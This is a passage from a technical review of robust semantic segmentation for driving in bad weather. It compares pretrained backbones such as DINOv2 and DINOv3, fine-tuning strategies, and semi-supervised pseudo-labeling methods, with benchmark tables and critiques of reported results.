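Augmentation, simulation and restoration are all ways to get more out of a narrow set of labeled photographs. A network can instead start from a backbone pretrained on a very large and varied image collection, so that the labeled street scenes are needed only to teach it the task. Most of the recent work that applies this approach to bad weather uses CLIP, DINOv2 or DINOv3.

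### How CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from photographs with captions. One network turns each image into a vector and another turns each caption into a vector, all of length 1. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $v_i$ and caption vectors $t_i$, training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

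together with the same loss for matching captions to images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity counts. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.07, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the only other caption in the batch. The first exponential is then about 17 times the second, so the correct caption gets a probability of about 95%. Photographs of buses in sun, in snow and at night all have "bus" in their captions, which pushes their vectors together. But a caption describes a whole image, and nothing in this loss requires accurate features for each part of it.

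DINOv2 and DINOv3, both from Meta, need no captions. Their backbone is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small square patches and outputs one feature vector per patch and one for the whole image. As Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe it, training works as follows:

1. A program cuts two large and eight small crops out of each image.
2. Two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher, process the crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.
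3. The student learns to produce, from one crop, the whole-image output that the teacher produces from another.
4. The program hides some patches from the student, which learns to predict the teacher's features for them.
5. A further loss term spreads the features of different images apart, so that the network cannot satisfy the other losses by giving every image the same output.

Matching different crops favors features that describe what the crops have in common. Predicting hidden patches favors local detail, which segmentation needs.

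DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for the largest DINOv2. Most of its training data are 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. The pool was sorted into clusters of similar images and sampled evenly across them, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

Longer training kept improving classification, but after about 200,000 steps it made segmentation worse, because patches had become similar to unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a loss they call Gram anchoring:

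$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \big\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \big\|_F^2$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch features, scaled to length 1, and the rows of $X_G$ are those of an earlier version of the network. Each product contains the similarity of every pair of patches. If a road patch and a sky patch had a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier version and now have 0.5, the loss pushes the similarity back toward 0.1. The features themselves can change as long as these similarities stay the same. In one test, adding the loss raised mIoU on ADE20k, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

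### Fewer labels and steadier features

The simplest test of such features is to freeze the backbone and train a single linear layer on top. On Cityscapes, this gave 81.1 mIoU with DINOv3 and 75.6 with DINOv2, but only 64.8 with SigLIP 2 and 61.1 with Perception Encoder, two newer models that learn from captions as CLIP does. A linear layer computes only one weighted sum of the features per class, so the features must already separate riders from pedestrians for the layer to tell them apart. The labels are needed only to fit the layer's weights. With DINOv3's 4,096 features and 19 classes, there are about 78,000 of these instead of billions, so fewer labels can be enough.

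There are two likely reasons why these features also survive a change in appearance. One is the variety of the pretraining images. A CLIP network trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs had no effective robustness in the accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues report. The other is the training method. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) suggests that DINOv3 resists blur and scaling because its pretraining matches differently blurred and scaled views of the same image. In *Align & Invert* (2025), the DINOv2 features of 100 photographs stayed close to the originals under strong blurring and shrinking. *The Constant Eye* (2026) compares features of the same driving scene in several visual styles. DINOv3's features for any one spot in the scene stayed close together, while those of a conventional backbone became fragmented, but the paper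 shows this only in pictures of the features, not in scores.

Further self-supervised training on street scenes does not seem to be enough to make a pretrained model robust to bad weather. *LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (2026) continued DINOv2's self-supervised training on images from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The resulting model performed much worse than a version that also learned from lidar, which suggests that images alone provide limited robustness at night and in rain.

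### Frozen backbones against specialized methods

*Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen backbones with methods designed for domain generalization. All of them were trained on GTAV, a set of 24,966 labeled street scenes from a video game, and tested on real photographs from Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary, a worldwide street collection. Frozen DINOv2-L, with about 300 million parameters, averaged 65.5 mIoU. HRDA, the best earlier specialized method in the comparison, averaged 55.9. Another table in the paper lists a later method, DGInStyle, at 57.8, which is still 7.7 points below DINOv2-L.

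The frozen backbones in this comparison are also larger than most of the older networks and use a newer segmentation head, Mask2Former, so comparing backbones of the same size with the same head is a fairer test of pretraining. Frozen CLIP-L averaged 52.9, below HRDA, while EVA02-L, which combines CLIP's features with the prediction of hidden image parts, averaged 58.9. The choice of pretraining made a difference of almost 13 points, and a large web collection alone did not guarantee a good result.

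### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning all the weights on the street scenes is the obvious next step, but it can backfire. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a small linear model.

Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ is a cue that appears only in fog. The training images contain no fog, so $x_2$ is zero in all of them. The pretrained backbone computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which already equals the correct output. A new head multiplies the feature by a number $v$, which starts at 0. If the backbone is frozen, training raises $v$ to 1 and the network is correct on every image, including foggy ones.

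Full fine-tuning also changes $b_1$, because $b_1$ affects the training error. With very small steps, training stops at $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$, whose product is 1, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because $x_2$ is always zero in training and so produces no gradient for $b_2$. The network now computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which underestimates the foggy cue by 21% without affecting the training loss.

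Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear head on frozen features across ten real distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but lower average accuracy on shifted data (59% versus 66%). They propose training the head first and then the whole network, so that the head starts the second stage close to its final value and the backbone changes much less. This method scored 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data and 1 point higher on familiar data. However, full fine-tuning did better than a frozen backbone when the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor.

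### Training a small part of the network

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small addition. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 contains about a million numbers, but with $r = 16$ the two factors contain 32,768, or 3% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained network. Afterwards a program can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and for all, so the finished network takes no longer to run.

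In *SoMA*, Yun, Chae and colleagues (2024) choose more carefully what to change. They split each weight matrix in DINOv2 into components, ranked them by strength and removed some. Removing the weakest components mainly affected classes that depend on fine texture or context, such as particular dog breeds, while stronger components affected many classes. SoMA therefore trains only the weakest components and freezes the early layers completely.

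Wei and colleagues' method, Rein-G, leaves the weights as they are and corrects the features between layers. Layer $i$ of the frozen backbone outputs a matrix $f_i$ with one row of $c$ features for each of $n$ patches. Rein-G then does the following:

1. It takes $m = 100$ learned vectors of length $c$, called tokens, which form the matrix $T_i$.
2. It compares every patch with every token. The softmax turns each patch's similarities into weights that sum to 1:

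$$S_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_i T_i^\top}{\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

3. It drops the first token and its weights. A patch that needs little correction can put most of its weight on that token, which leaves little for the others.
4. It passes the remaining tokens through a small learned layer and averages them for each patch with the weights in $S_i$. This gives a first correction, $\Delta \bar f_i$.
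5. A second small network turns $\Delta \bar f_i + f_i$ into the final correction $\Delta f_i$, and the next layer receives $f_i + \Delta f_i$.

Patches of road and patches of a cyclist resemble different tokens, so they get different corrections. The backbone uses the same small learned layers throughout, and each backbone layer's token matrix is a product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA. For DINOv2-L, this leaves 2.99 million parameters to train, just under 1% of the backbone's 304 million. That count excludes the segmentation head, whose weights take up about eight times as much storage as Rein-G's.

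The table gives mIoU for Wei and colleagues' main comparison. The GTAV figures are averages over the three real datasets, and the ACDC figures are for models trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's validation images. Radio combines the features of several pretrained models, and InternVL-C is the image part of a large model for images and text.

| Backbone | Parameters | GTAV: full | GTAV: frozen | GTAV: Rein-G | ACDC: full | ACDC: frozen | ACDC: Rein-G |
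|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 0.3 billion | 53.0 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| EVA02-L | 0.3 billion | 62.5 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 69.4 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.3 billion | 61.7 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 62.0 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Radio-G | 1.1 billion | 66.4 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 70.9 | 64.1 | 72.2 |
| InternVL-C | 6 billion | – | 61.1 | 66.8 | – | 63.4 | 68.1 |

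Full fine-tuning did worse than freezing only for DINOv2. For the other backbones, it matched or beat freezing, by as much as 10 points for EVA02 on ACDC. This fits Kumar and colleagues' exceptions, because those backbones' frozen features suit segmentation less well, so changing them can help more. The usual warning against full fine-tuning therefore applies to backbones that are already good at the task.

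Rein-G had the best score in every comparison except EVA02 on ACDC, but its advantage over freezing DINOv2-L on ACDC was only 0.4 points. Changing the rank of the token matrices moved the GTAV average by up to 0.7 points, so a difference of 0.4 means little. LoRA on DINOv2-L scored 65.3 and 71.6, about the same as freezing. SoMA scored 68.2 on the GTAV test, slightly ahead of Rein-G with DINOv2-L. Adding training data helped more than any of these choices, with two other synthetic datasets alongside GTAV raising Rein-G with DINOv2-L from 67.5 to 71.6.

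Wei and colleagues attribute the weak results of full fine-tuning to overfitting. Full fine-tuning had the lowest training loss and the frozen backbone had the highest, but Rein-G, whose loss was in between, did best on new data. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports a similar result with DINOv3 on a different task, finding edited regions in photographs. LoRA's average score over five datasets was 0.77, compared with 0.68 for full fine-tuning.

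### From clear Cityscapes to ACDC

Domain generalization from Cityscapes to ACDC is the most direct test of whether clear-weather labels are enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Tune*, start from the observation that DINOv2's feature maps contain artifacts, and that fine-tuning with added tokens does not remove them. They added fog, noise and other disturbances to images and found that the changes lay mostly in the lowest and highest spatial frequencies. Causal-Tune therefore converts each layer's features to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform and multiplies them by a filter:

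$$G(\rho) = e^{-\rho^2/(2R_H^2)} - e^{-\rho^2/(2R_L^2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the spatial frequency regardless of direction, $R_L$ is 0.2 and $R_H$ is 0.7. If frequencies run from 0 to 1, the filter removes a constant signal and passes about 73% of a pattern at 0.5 and 36% of one at 1. Learned tokens then refine what remains, much as in Rein-G, and the inverse transform turns it back into ordinary features. The paper calls the middle frequencies causal, but its only evidence is that they change less than the others. It is also unclear how completely the method discards the other frequencies, since one of its equations adds the result to the layer's unfiltered output.

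Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) present a newer method, SIFR, in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*. It runs two frozen backbones in parallel, using CLIP for the meaning of the scene and DINOv2 for its structure. The network learns which frequencies to strengthen in each backbone's features. It also rescales the features in the segmentation head using the mean and spread of their low-frequency part, because haze and dim light mostly change that part.

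The next table compares how these methods perform on ACDC's validation images after they are trained on Cityscapes. RobustNet and CMFormer do not use a large pretrained vision model. Rein is the 2024 version of Rein-G, and FADA is another method that processes features by frequency.

| Method | Backbone | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | ResNet | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
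| CMFormer (2024) | Transformer | 77.8 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 33.7 |
| Rein (2024) | DINOv2 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| FADA (2024) | DINOv2 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 57.4 |
| Causal-Tune (2025) | DINOv2 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 56.2 |
| SIFR (2026) | CLIP and DINOv2 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

In snow, Causal-Tune outperforms Rein by 4.8 points but FADA, an earlier frequency-based method, by only 1.9, and at night it falls behind FADA. Bai and colleagues report that their method, SIFR, achieves the best results in snow, fog and at night, but their ACDC comparison omits Causal-Tune. Causal-Tune matches SIFR in snow and is a point ahead in rain, while SIFR is clearly ahead in fog.

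Pretrained backbones made the biggest difference at night, where Rein scored 22 points more than CMFormer. In the two years since, night scores have risen by only 2 points, compared with more than 4 in fog and snow.

Unfamiliar roads and an unfamiliar camera, rather than weather, probably explain several points of the remaining loss in the daytime conditions. In the Bosch experiments described earlier, REIN was also trained on ACDC's own clear photographs, and it scored 4.0 points higher in fog than in the table above, 6.2 higher in rain and 6.4 higher in snow, but only 1.9 higher at night. Other differences between the two setups may have contributed to these gains.

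After training only on Cityscapes, Rein-G scored 77.6 overall on ACDC's test images, with 76.4 in fog, 78.2 in rain, 79.5 in snow and 70.6 at night. HRNet, trained on ACDC's bad-weather labels in 2021, reached 75.0 overall and 65.3 at night. A good backbone trained on clear-weather labels has thus overtaken an older network trained on thousands of hours of bad-weather annotation. Night is still the weakest condition, but by 6 points, compared with 15 on the validation images. A few rare classes can probably account for much of the difference between these two gaps, since there are only about 100 validation images per condition.

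### What larger backbones add

The largest backbones don't have the best scores. DINOv2-G has almost four times as many parameters as DINOv2-L, but its frozen results differed by less than half a point and its Rein-G results by less than one. InternVL-C, with 6 billion parameters, scored nearly 4 points lower on ACDC than DINOv2-L. Siméoni and colleagues found something similar with a linear layer on Cityscapes. DINOv3 reached 81.1, but Web-DINO, another self-supervised model with 7 billion parameters, reached only 68.3, well below the much smaller DINOv2. The data and the training method matter at least as much as the size. DINOv3 is also a better starting point when unlabeled bad-weather images are available, according to *ICM*.

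Networks with strong pretrained backbones can also fail badly on sensor noise. Wei and colleagues tested Rein-G on Cityscapes images with artificial corruptions at the highest severity. It scored 79.5 in fog and 81.5 with changed brightness, but only 13.1 with shot noise, the photon noise that dominates dark images, and 6.2 with Gaussian noise. HGFormer, an older network without such a backbone, scored 32.9 with shot noise and 27.2 with Gaussian noise. Averaged over all 16 corruptions, the two networks scored almost the same. DINOv3 may be less sensitive to noise. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, the strongest Gaussian noise lowered its score on one dataset only from 0.907 to 0.892, although the task and the noise levels were different.

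### The cost of running them in a vehicle

DINOv3's large version needs 721 billion operations to process an image of 512 by 512 pixels. SIFR's test procedure covers a full ACDC image with 18 overlapping windows of that size. One image would therefore take about 13 trillion operations, not counting the segmentation head, and a single camera recording ten images per second would require about 130 trillion operations per second. DINOv3's 7-billion-parameter model would need 20 times as many. Using windows without overlap would roughly halve these figures, but a car usually has several cameras, and each would add to the total.

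Siméoni and colleagues therefore used distillation, training smaller networks to reproduce the largest model's outputs. The table compares these networks, all with frozen backbones. ObjectNet contains images of household objects in unusual positions.

| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Billion operations (512 × 512) | ImageNet, corrected labels | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ADE20k mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
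| ViT-S | 21 million | 63 | 87.0% | 60.4% | 50.9% | 47.0 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% | 51.8 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 721 | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% | 54.9 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1,903 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% | 54.8 |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 14,515 | 90.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% | 55.9 |

The largest model is hardly better than ViT-H+, which needs about an eighth of the computation. ViT-S scores only 3 points lower than ViT-L on ordinary photographs, but 28 points lower on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 24 points lower on ObjectNet. An engineer who tested a compact backbone only on ordinary photographs would therefore miss most of the drop.

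Small backbones also do poorly in bad weather, which these tests don't include. *LASA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen CLIP ResNet-50 backbone and trained the rest of the network on GTAV, shifting image features toward text descriptions such as "a car in rain" during training. On ACDC it scored 51.3 in fog, 50.3 in snow, 43.3 in rain and 23.7 at night. The night score, though still very low, was almost 9 points above the previous best for that backbone and training set. Backbone size explains only part of the gap with SIFR, because training on game images makes the task harder than training on Cityscapes.

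A convolutional design can offer a better trade-off between accuracy and computation on some hardware. DINOv3's large ConvNeXt version needs 152 billion operations, fewer than ViT-B, and scores higher than ViT-B on ImageNet-R (82.4%) but lower on ADE20k (47.8). Sharing one frozen backbone among segmentation, detection and depth estimation also saves computation, because the car runs it only once per image. Sharing is harder with Rein-G or LoRA, because each changes the features for one task, and a second task with its own corrections needs another pass through the backbone.

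## Learning from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones

Even a network with a good pretrained backbone needs some labels for its task. A camera that records ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour, and people can label only a tiny share of them. Semi-supervised learning trains on both the labeled and the unlabeled images. Most current methods use pseudo-labels, meaning that the network predicts the classes in an unlabeled image and then trains on those predictions as if they were correct.

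A network can learn from its own answers because it produces each answer from an easy version of an image and must then give the same answer for a hard version.

### How pseudo-labeling works

As in DINOv2's pretraining, the usual method keeps two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student trains on a few labeled images in the ordinary way.
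2. A program makes a lightly altered copy of each unlabeled image by cropping, resizing or mirroring it, and the teacher predicts class probabilities for every pixel.
3. Where the highest probability reaches a threshold, often 0.95, the program keeps that class as the pixel's pseudo-label. It ignores the other pixels.
4. The program then alters the image strongly, for instance by changing its colors, blurring it and pasting in a rectangle from another image. The student learns to predict the pseudo-labels on this version.
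5. The teacher's weights move a little toward the student's.

The student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} \ell(p_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U} \mathbb{1}\big[\max_c q_{j,c} \ge \tau\big]\; \ell(p_j, \hat y_j)$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the labeled and unlabeled pixels in the batch and $\ell$ is cross-entropy. The student's prediction is $p$, the teacher's is $q$, and $\hat y_j$ is the teacher's most probable class for pixel $j$. The bracket equals 1 if the pixel passes the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is usually 1.

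The teacher's weights $\theta_T$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta_S$:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_T + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_S$$

With $\gamma = 0.996$, the teacher's weights move 0.4% of the way toward the student's at each step, and cover about 63% of a lasting change within 250 steps. Brief jumps in the student's weights therefore hardly affect the pseudo-labels.

The two versions of the image have to differ in how strongly they are altered. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined the threshold with light and strong alterations, and also tested removing that difference on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. When the copy used for labeling was strongly altered too, training broke down early. When both copies were only lightly altered, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance.

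### Repeated errors and lost classes

Suppose 60 of 100 unlabeled pixels pass the threshold and the teacher is right about 90% of them. The student then receives 54 correct labels and 6 wrong ones, and the other 40 pixels have no effect. If the threshold were zero and 80% of the teacher's predictions were right, the student would receive 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. The lower threshold adds 26 correct labels but doubles the share of wrong ones from 10% to 20%.

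Random errors in the teacher's labels do limited damage because the correct labels outweigh them, but systematic errors do more because training reinforces them. Suppose the teacher labels a cyclist's pixel as pedestrian with a probability of 0.96. On the altered copy of the image, the student gives pedestrian a probability of 0.70, for a loss of 0.36. Training raises that probability to 0.97 and lowers the loss to 0.03. The student is now more certain of a wrong answer, even though the lower loss looks like progress. The teacher is then updated from the student's weights and repeats the wrong label with more confidence.

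Pseudo-labeling works worst for rare classes. Suppose 10 of the 100 pixels show riders. The teacher confidently labels 4 of them "pedestrian" and 1 "rider", and is unsure about the other 5. Riders make up 10% of the pixels, but only 1 of the 60 pseudo-labels is "rider", and the student trains on four times as many wrong labels for riders as correct ones. After more rounds, the teacher's confidence in the one correct label may drop below the threshold, leaving only the human labels to teach the student what riders look like. Faint, distant people in fog could disappear from training in the same way.

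A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because the harmful errors are confident ones. *When Confidence Fails* (Liu and Liu, 2025) points out that overconfidence gets worse when labels are scarce, and that discarding uncertain pixels removes training signal from the difficult regions where the network most needs it. The paper's method also takes into account how the remaining probability is distributed. If a pixel is 90% road and the other 10% is all sidewalk, the label is less trustworthy than if the 10% is spread evenly over the other classes. With a ResNet and 92 labeled images from Pascal VOC, the method scored 76.8 mIoU, compared with 75.2 for UniMatch V1, a widely used successor of FixMatch.

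The best threshold also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, 0.95 worked best, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. On Cityscapes, Yang, Zhao and Zhao (2024) found in *UniMatch V2* that scores rose as the threshold fell and were highest at zero. Most of a street scene is road, building and sky, which are easy to classify, so the uncertain pixels probably include much of what the model still has to learn.

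### From FixMatch to UniMatch V2

FixMatch was designed for classifying whole images. UniMatch V1, from 2023, applied the method to segmentation and trained the student to match the pseudo-labels on more versions of each image: two strongly altered copies, and a lightly altered copy with half of its feature channels set to zero.

UniMatch V2 drops that third copy and instead removes channels from the two strongly altered ones. One copy keeps a random half of the channels and the other keeps the remaining half, so the student has to produce the same prediction from two separate sets of features. V2 also takes its pseudo-labels from an averaged teacher, whereas V1 used the student itself, and replaces the ResNet backbone with DINOv2.

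The table gives Yang and colleagues' mIoU on Cityscapes by number of labeled images. DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B are small and medium versions of the backbone. The semi-supervised methods use the rest of the 2,975 training images without their labels.

| Backbone and training | 186 labels | 372 | 744 | 1,488 | All 2,975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, labels only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 78.0 | – |
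| ResNet-101, UniMatch V1 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 79.5 | – |
| DINOv2-S, labels only | 77.2 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| DINOv2-S, UniMatch V2 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 | – |
| DINOv2-B, labels only | 80.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| DINOv2-B, UniMatch V2 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 85.1 | – |

With 186 labels, UniMatch V2 comes within 1.6 points of full supervision. Much of the improvement over older results comes from the backbone, but how much depends on the order in which the changes are counted. UniMatch V2 scores 17.3 points higher than a ResNet trained only on the labeled images. If the backbone is changed first, it adds 14.5 points and the unlabeled images add another 2.8. If the unlabeled images come first, they add 10.3 points, and the new backbone and method add 7.0. The gains overlap because the backbone and the unlabeled images both supply general visual knowledge that a few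 labels can't. The split is rough because the segmentation head changed along with the backbone.

The 2.8-point gain is still worthwhile. Judging by the labels-only scores, reaching 83.6 without unlabeled images would take about 400 more labeled ones. Labeling each image takes 1.5 hours, so the unlabeled images save roughly 600 hours of annotation. The benefit shrinks as the number of labeled images grows. When Yang and colleagues used all 2,975 labeled images and added 20,000 unlabeled ones, the score rose only from 85.2 to 85.5.

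On harder data, models trained with few labels fall further short of full supervision. With 316 labeled images from ADE20k, UniMatch V2 scored 38.7, compared with 32.1 for training on the labeled images alone and 54.1 for full supervision. FixMatch with the same backbone and an averaged teacher reached 37.8, so the later refinements account for little of the gain. Newer methods also bring small improvements. *Segmenting Visuals With Querying Words* (2025), which adds language to guide the segmentation, reports 0.6 points more than UniMatch V2 on Cityscapes with 186 labels.

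Freezing the backbone worked well for DINOv2 in unfamiliar weather but is a poor choice here. With 186 labels, it lowered DINOv2-B's score from 83.6 to 79.8, below what fine-tuning achieved without any unlabeled images. The test images come from the same dataset as the training images, and Kumar and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning did better on familiar data.

### When unlabeled images make things worse

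Pseudo-labels can lower accuracy even with a strong backbone. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, chose six classification datasets on which frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features do poorly. Fine-tuning DINOv2 with LoRA on the labeled images alone gave an average accuracy of 56.0%, and adding unlabeled images with FixMatch lowered it to 47.6%. On a depth task made from KITTI's driving images, with ten labels per class, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 42.9%.

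The difference probably comes from the quality of the initial pseudo-labels. DINOv2-B scores 80.8 mIoU on Cityscapes with 186 labels, so most of its pseudo-labels are right. In these classification tasks, nearly half were probably wrong. The group fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, had the four resulting networks vote on every image, and trained on the averaged votes without a threshold. This raised the average score to 61.2%. Voting can correct errors that a single teacher would repeat, because different networks make different mistakes.

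Results also depend on the method. In *μMatch* (2026), a study of electron-microscope images, UniMatch V2 on a pretrained backbone raised the score for cell nuclei from 0.375 to 0.574, while FixMatch lowered the results in every case. Developers should therefore always compare a semi-supervised method with fine-tuning on the labeled images alone.

### Coarse labels, chosen images and single examples

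Annotators can also save time by drawing rough outlines. In Cityscapes, they can label about a dozen images coarsely in the time it takes to label one finely. Leaving uncertain areas blank does less harm than drawing wrong boundaries, because the loss skips blank pixels but the network learns the wrong boundaries.

Pascal VOC has 1,464 precisely labeled images and 9,118 with rougher masks. Yang and colleagues' DINOv2-B network scored 88.3 when they trained it with the precise masks alone, 86.5 when they added the rough masks, and 90.8 when they replaced the rough masks with pseudo-labels for the same images. For a network this good, its own predictions were better training data than rough human masks. Rough masks may still help a weaker network, or mark rare objects that the teacher would miss.

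Active learning instead uses the labeling time on the most useful images. A network trained on a few labels scores the unlabeled images, usually by how uncertain its predictions are. People label the highest-ranked ones, the network trains again, and the cycle repeats. Picking images at random is surprisingly hard to beat.

When very few images are labeled, accuracy depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labeled image per class. Random choices gave a median accuracy of 64%, the most typical images gave 78%, and unusual ones gave 10%, no better than guessing. With so few labels, choosing the images that most confuse the network could work worse than choosing at random. The researchers' way of finding typical images isn't practical, though, because it used networks trained on all the labels.

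Segmentation results also depend on which images are labeled. In *Learning To See In The Dark and Beyond* (Ramesh, 2023), a thesis on robot vision at night, a network adapted to thermal images and then fine-tuned on 20 randomly chosen labeled ones averaged 74.9 mIoU, but the result varied by 8.7 points between selections. With 50 images, it varied by 3.0 points.

Choosing which images to label can't improve the average much when many labels are available, since UniMatch V2 already comes within 0.1 points of full supervision with a random half of the Cityscapes labels. Selection could help more on ADE20k, or when the aim is to find riders and other rare classes that a random sample may miss. Selecting images by the network's uncertainty is risky in bad weather, because the uncertainty may come from fog that has destroyed the information in the image. Annotators could label such an image with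 the help of a clear-day photograph, but the network would still have nothing to learn from.

Few-shot segmentation tries to segment a new class from only one or a few labeled examples. *RAP* (2026) does this without any training. DINOv3 finds the parts of a new image whose features match the labeled example, and SAM2, a model that outlines whatever a user points to, turns the matching points into a mask. Using a separate model for the matching makes sense, because SAM2's predecessor learned to outline objects without identifying their class. When the predecessor was used as the backbone for UniMatch V2, it scored 63.2 on Pascal with 183 labeled images, compared with 87.9 for DINOv2-B.

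This could be a quick way to add a class such as wheelchairs to a driving system, but *RAP* and *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) both work on medical images. A street at night is harder because an example photographed by day has to match an object that may be barely visible.

### Fewer labels and bad weather

Training with unlabeled images reduces the need for labels but does not guarantee a reliable network. Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, compared UniMatch V2 with the same network trained only on labeled images. UniMatch V2 was more accurate, but on Cityscapes the labels-only network's confidence usually matched its accuracy better. In one unlabeled region of an image, the labels-only network gave a noisy prediction with high uncertainty, while UniMatch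 V2 predicted several people with low uncertainty. Pseudo-labels probably encourage this overconfidence, since the loss keeps falling until the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of 1, whether or not that answer is right.

The group also tested both networks in simulated rain and fog. They conclude that UniMatch V2's accuracy is more robust but its confidence remains unreliable. UniMatch V2's unlabeled images were clear-weather scenes from Cityscapes, so it could learn about fog only indirectly, through altered colors and blur.

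Chai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge*, used unlabeled images that show bad weather. The competition uses WeatherProof, a dataset of more than 174,000 real images that pairs clear views with views of almost the same scene in rain, fog or snow. The group trained UniMatch V2 with a frozen DINOv2-B backbone, using labels for the clear images and pseudo-labels for the degraded ones. Reported mIoU rose from 0.69 with clear images alone to 0.79, and to 0.80 when the group combined predictions from several altered copies of each test image.

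A gain of ten points without any bad-weather labels is impressive, but at least one column of the results must be wrong. The results list the same values for mIoU and for the Dice score, another measure of overlap. For any one class, Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so an IoU of 0.79 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.88. The two averages can match only if every class scores exactly 0 or 1. If the values are Dice scores, the final mIoU is closer to 0.67 than 0.80.

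The task also differs from driving. WeatherProof's ten classes include road, trees, buildings and several kinds of terrain, but no cars or people, so the result doesn't measure performance on the small objects that fog hides first. Each clear image's labels should nearly fit its degraded partner, so training on the degraded images with those labels would be the natural comparison, but the group doesn't report it.

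*WeatherSeg* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) averages the predictions of two teachers and adds a module that reweights the classes for each image. Zhang and colleagues argue that using two teachers halves the variance of the pseudo-labels, but this assumes that the teachers' errors are nearly uncorrelated. The errors are probably correlated, because both teachers are running averages of the same student and a loss term pushes their predictions together. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging leaves a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance, so at a correlation of 0.9 it would remove only 5%.

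Much of the evidence for *WeatherSeg* comes from scenes in the CARLA simulator and from SegNet, FCN and U-Net, networks from the mid-2010s. In simulated night rain, the reweighting module raised SegNet from 73.1 to 95.8 mIoU. Its average gain over all conditions and networks was only 0.83 points, so it must have barely changed mIoU, or lowered it, in most other cases.

*WeatherSeg* also reports 69.2 mIoU on ACDC with an eighth of the labels, compared with 66.1 for UniMatch. But its one-sixteenth split has 251 images, which implies about 4,000 labeled images in total. ACDC has only 1,600 for training, and its test labels are not public, so these scores can't be compared with others on ACDC. The tests also leave out UniMatch V2 with DINOv2, so the paper gives little reason to prefer two teachers.

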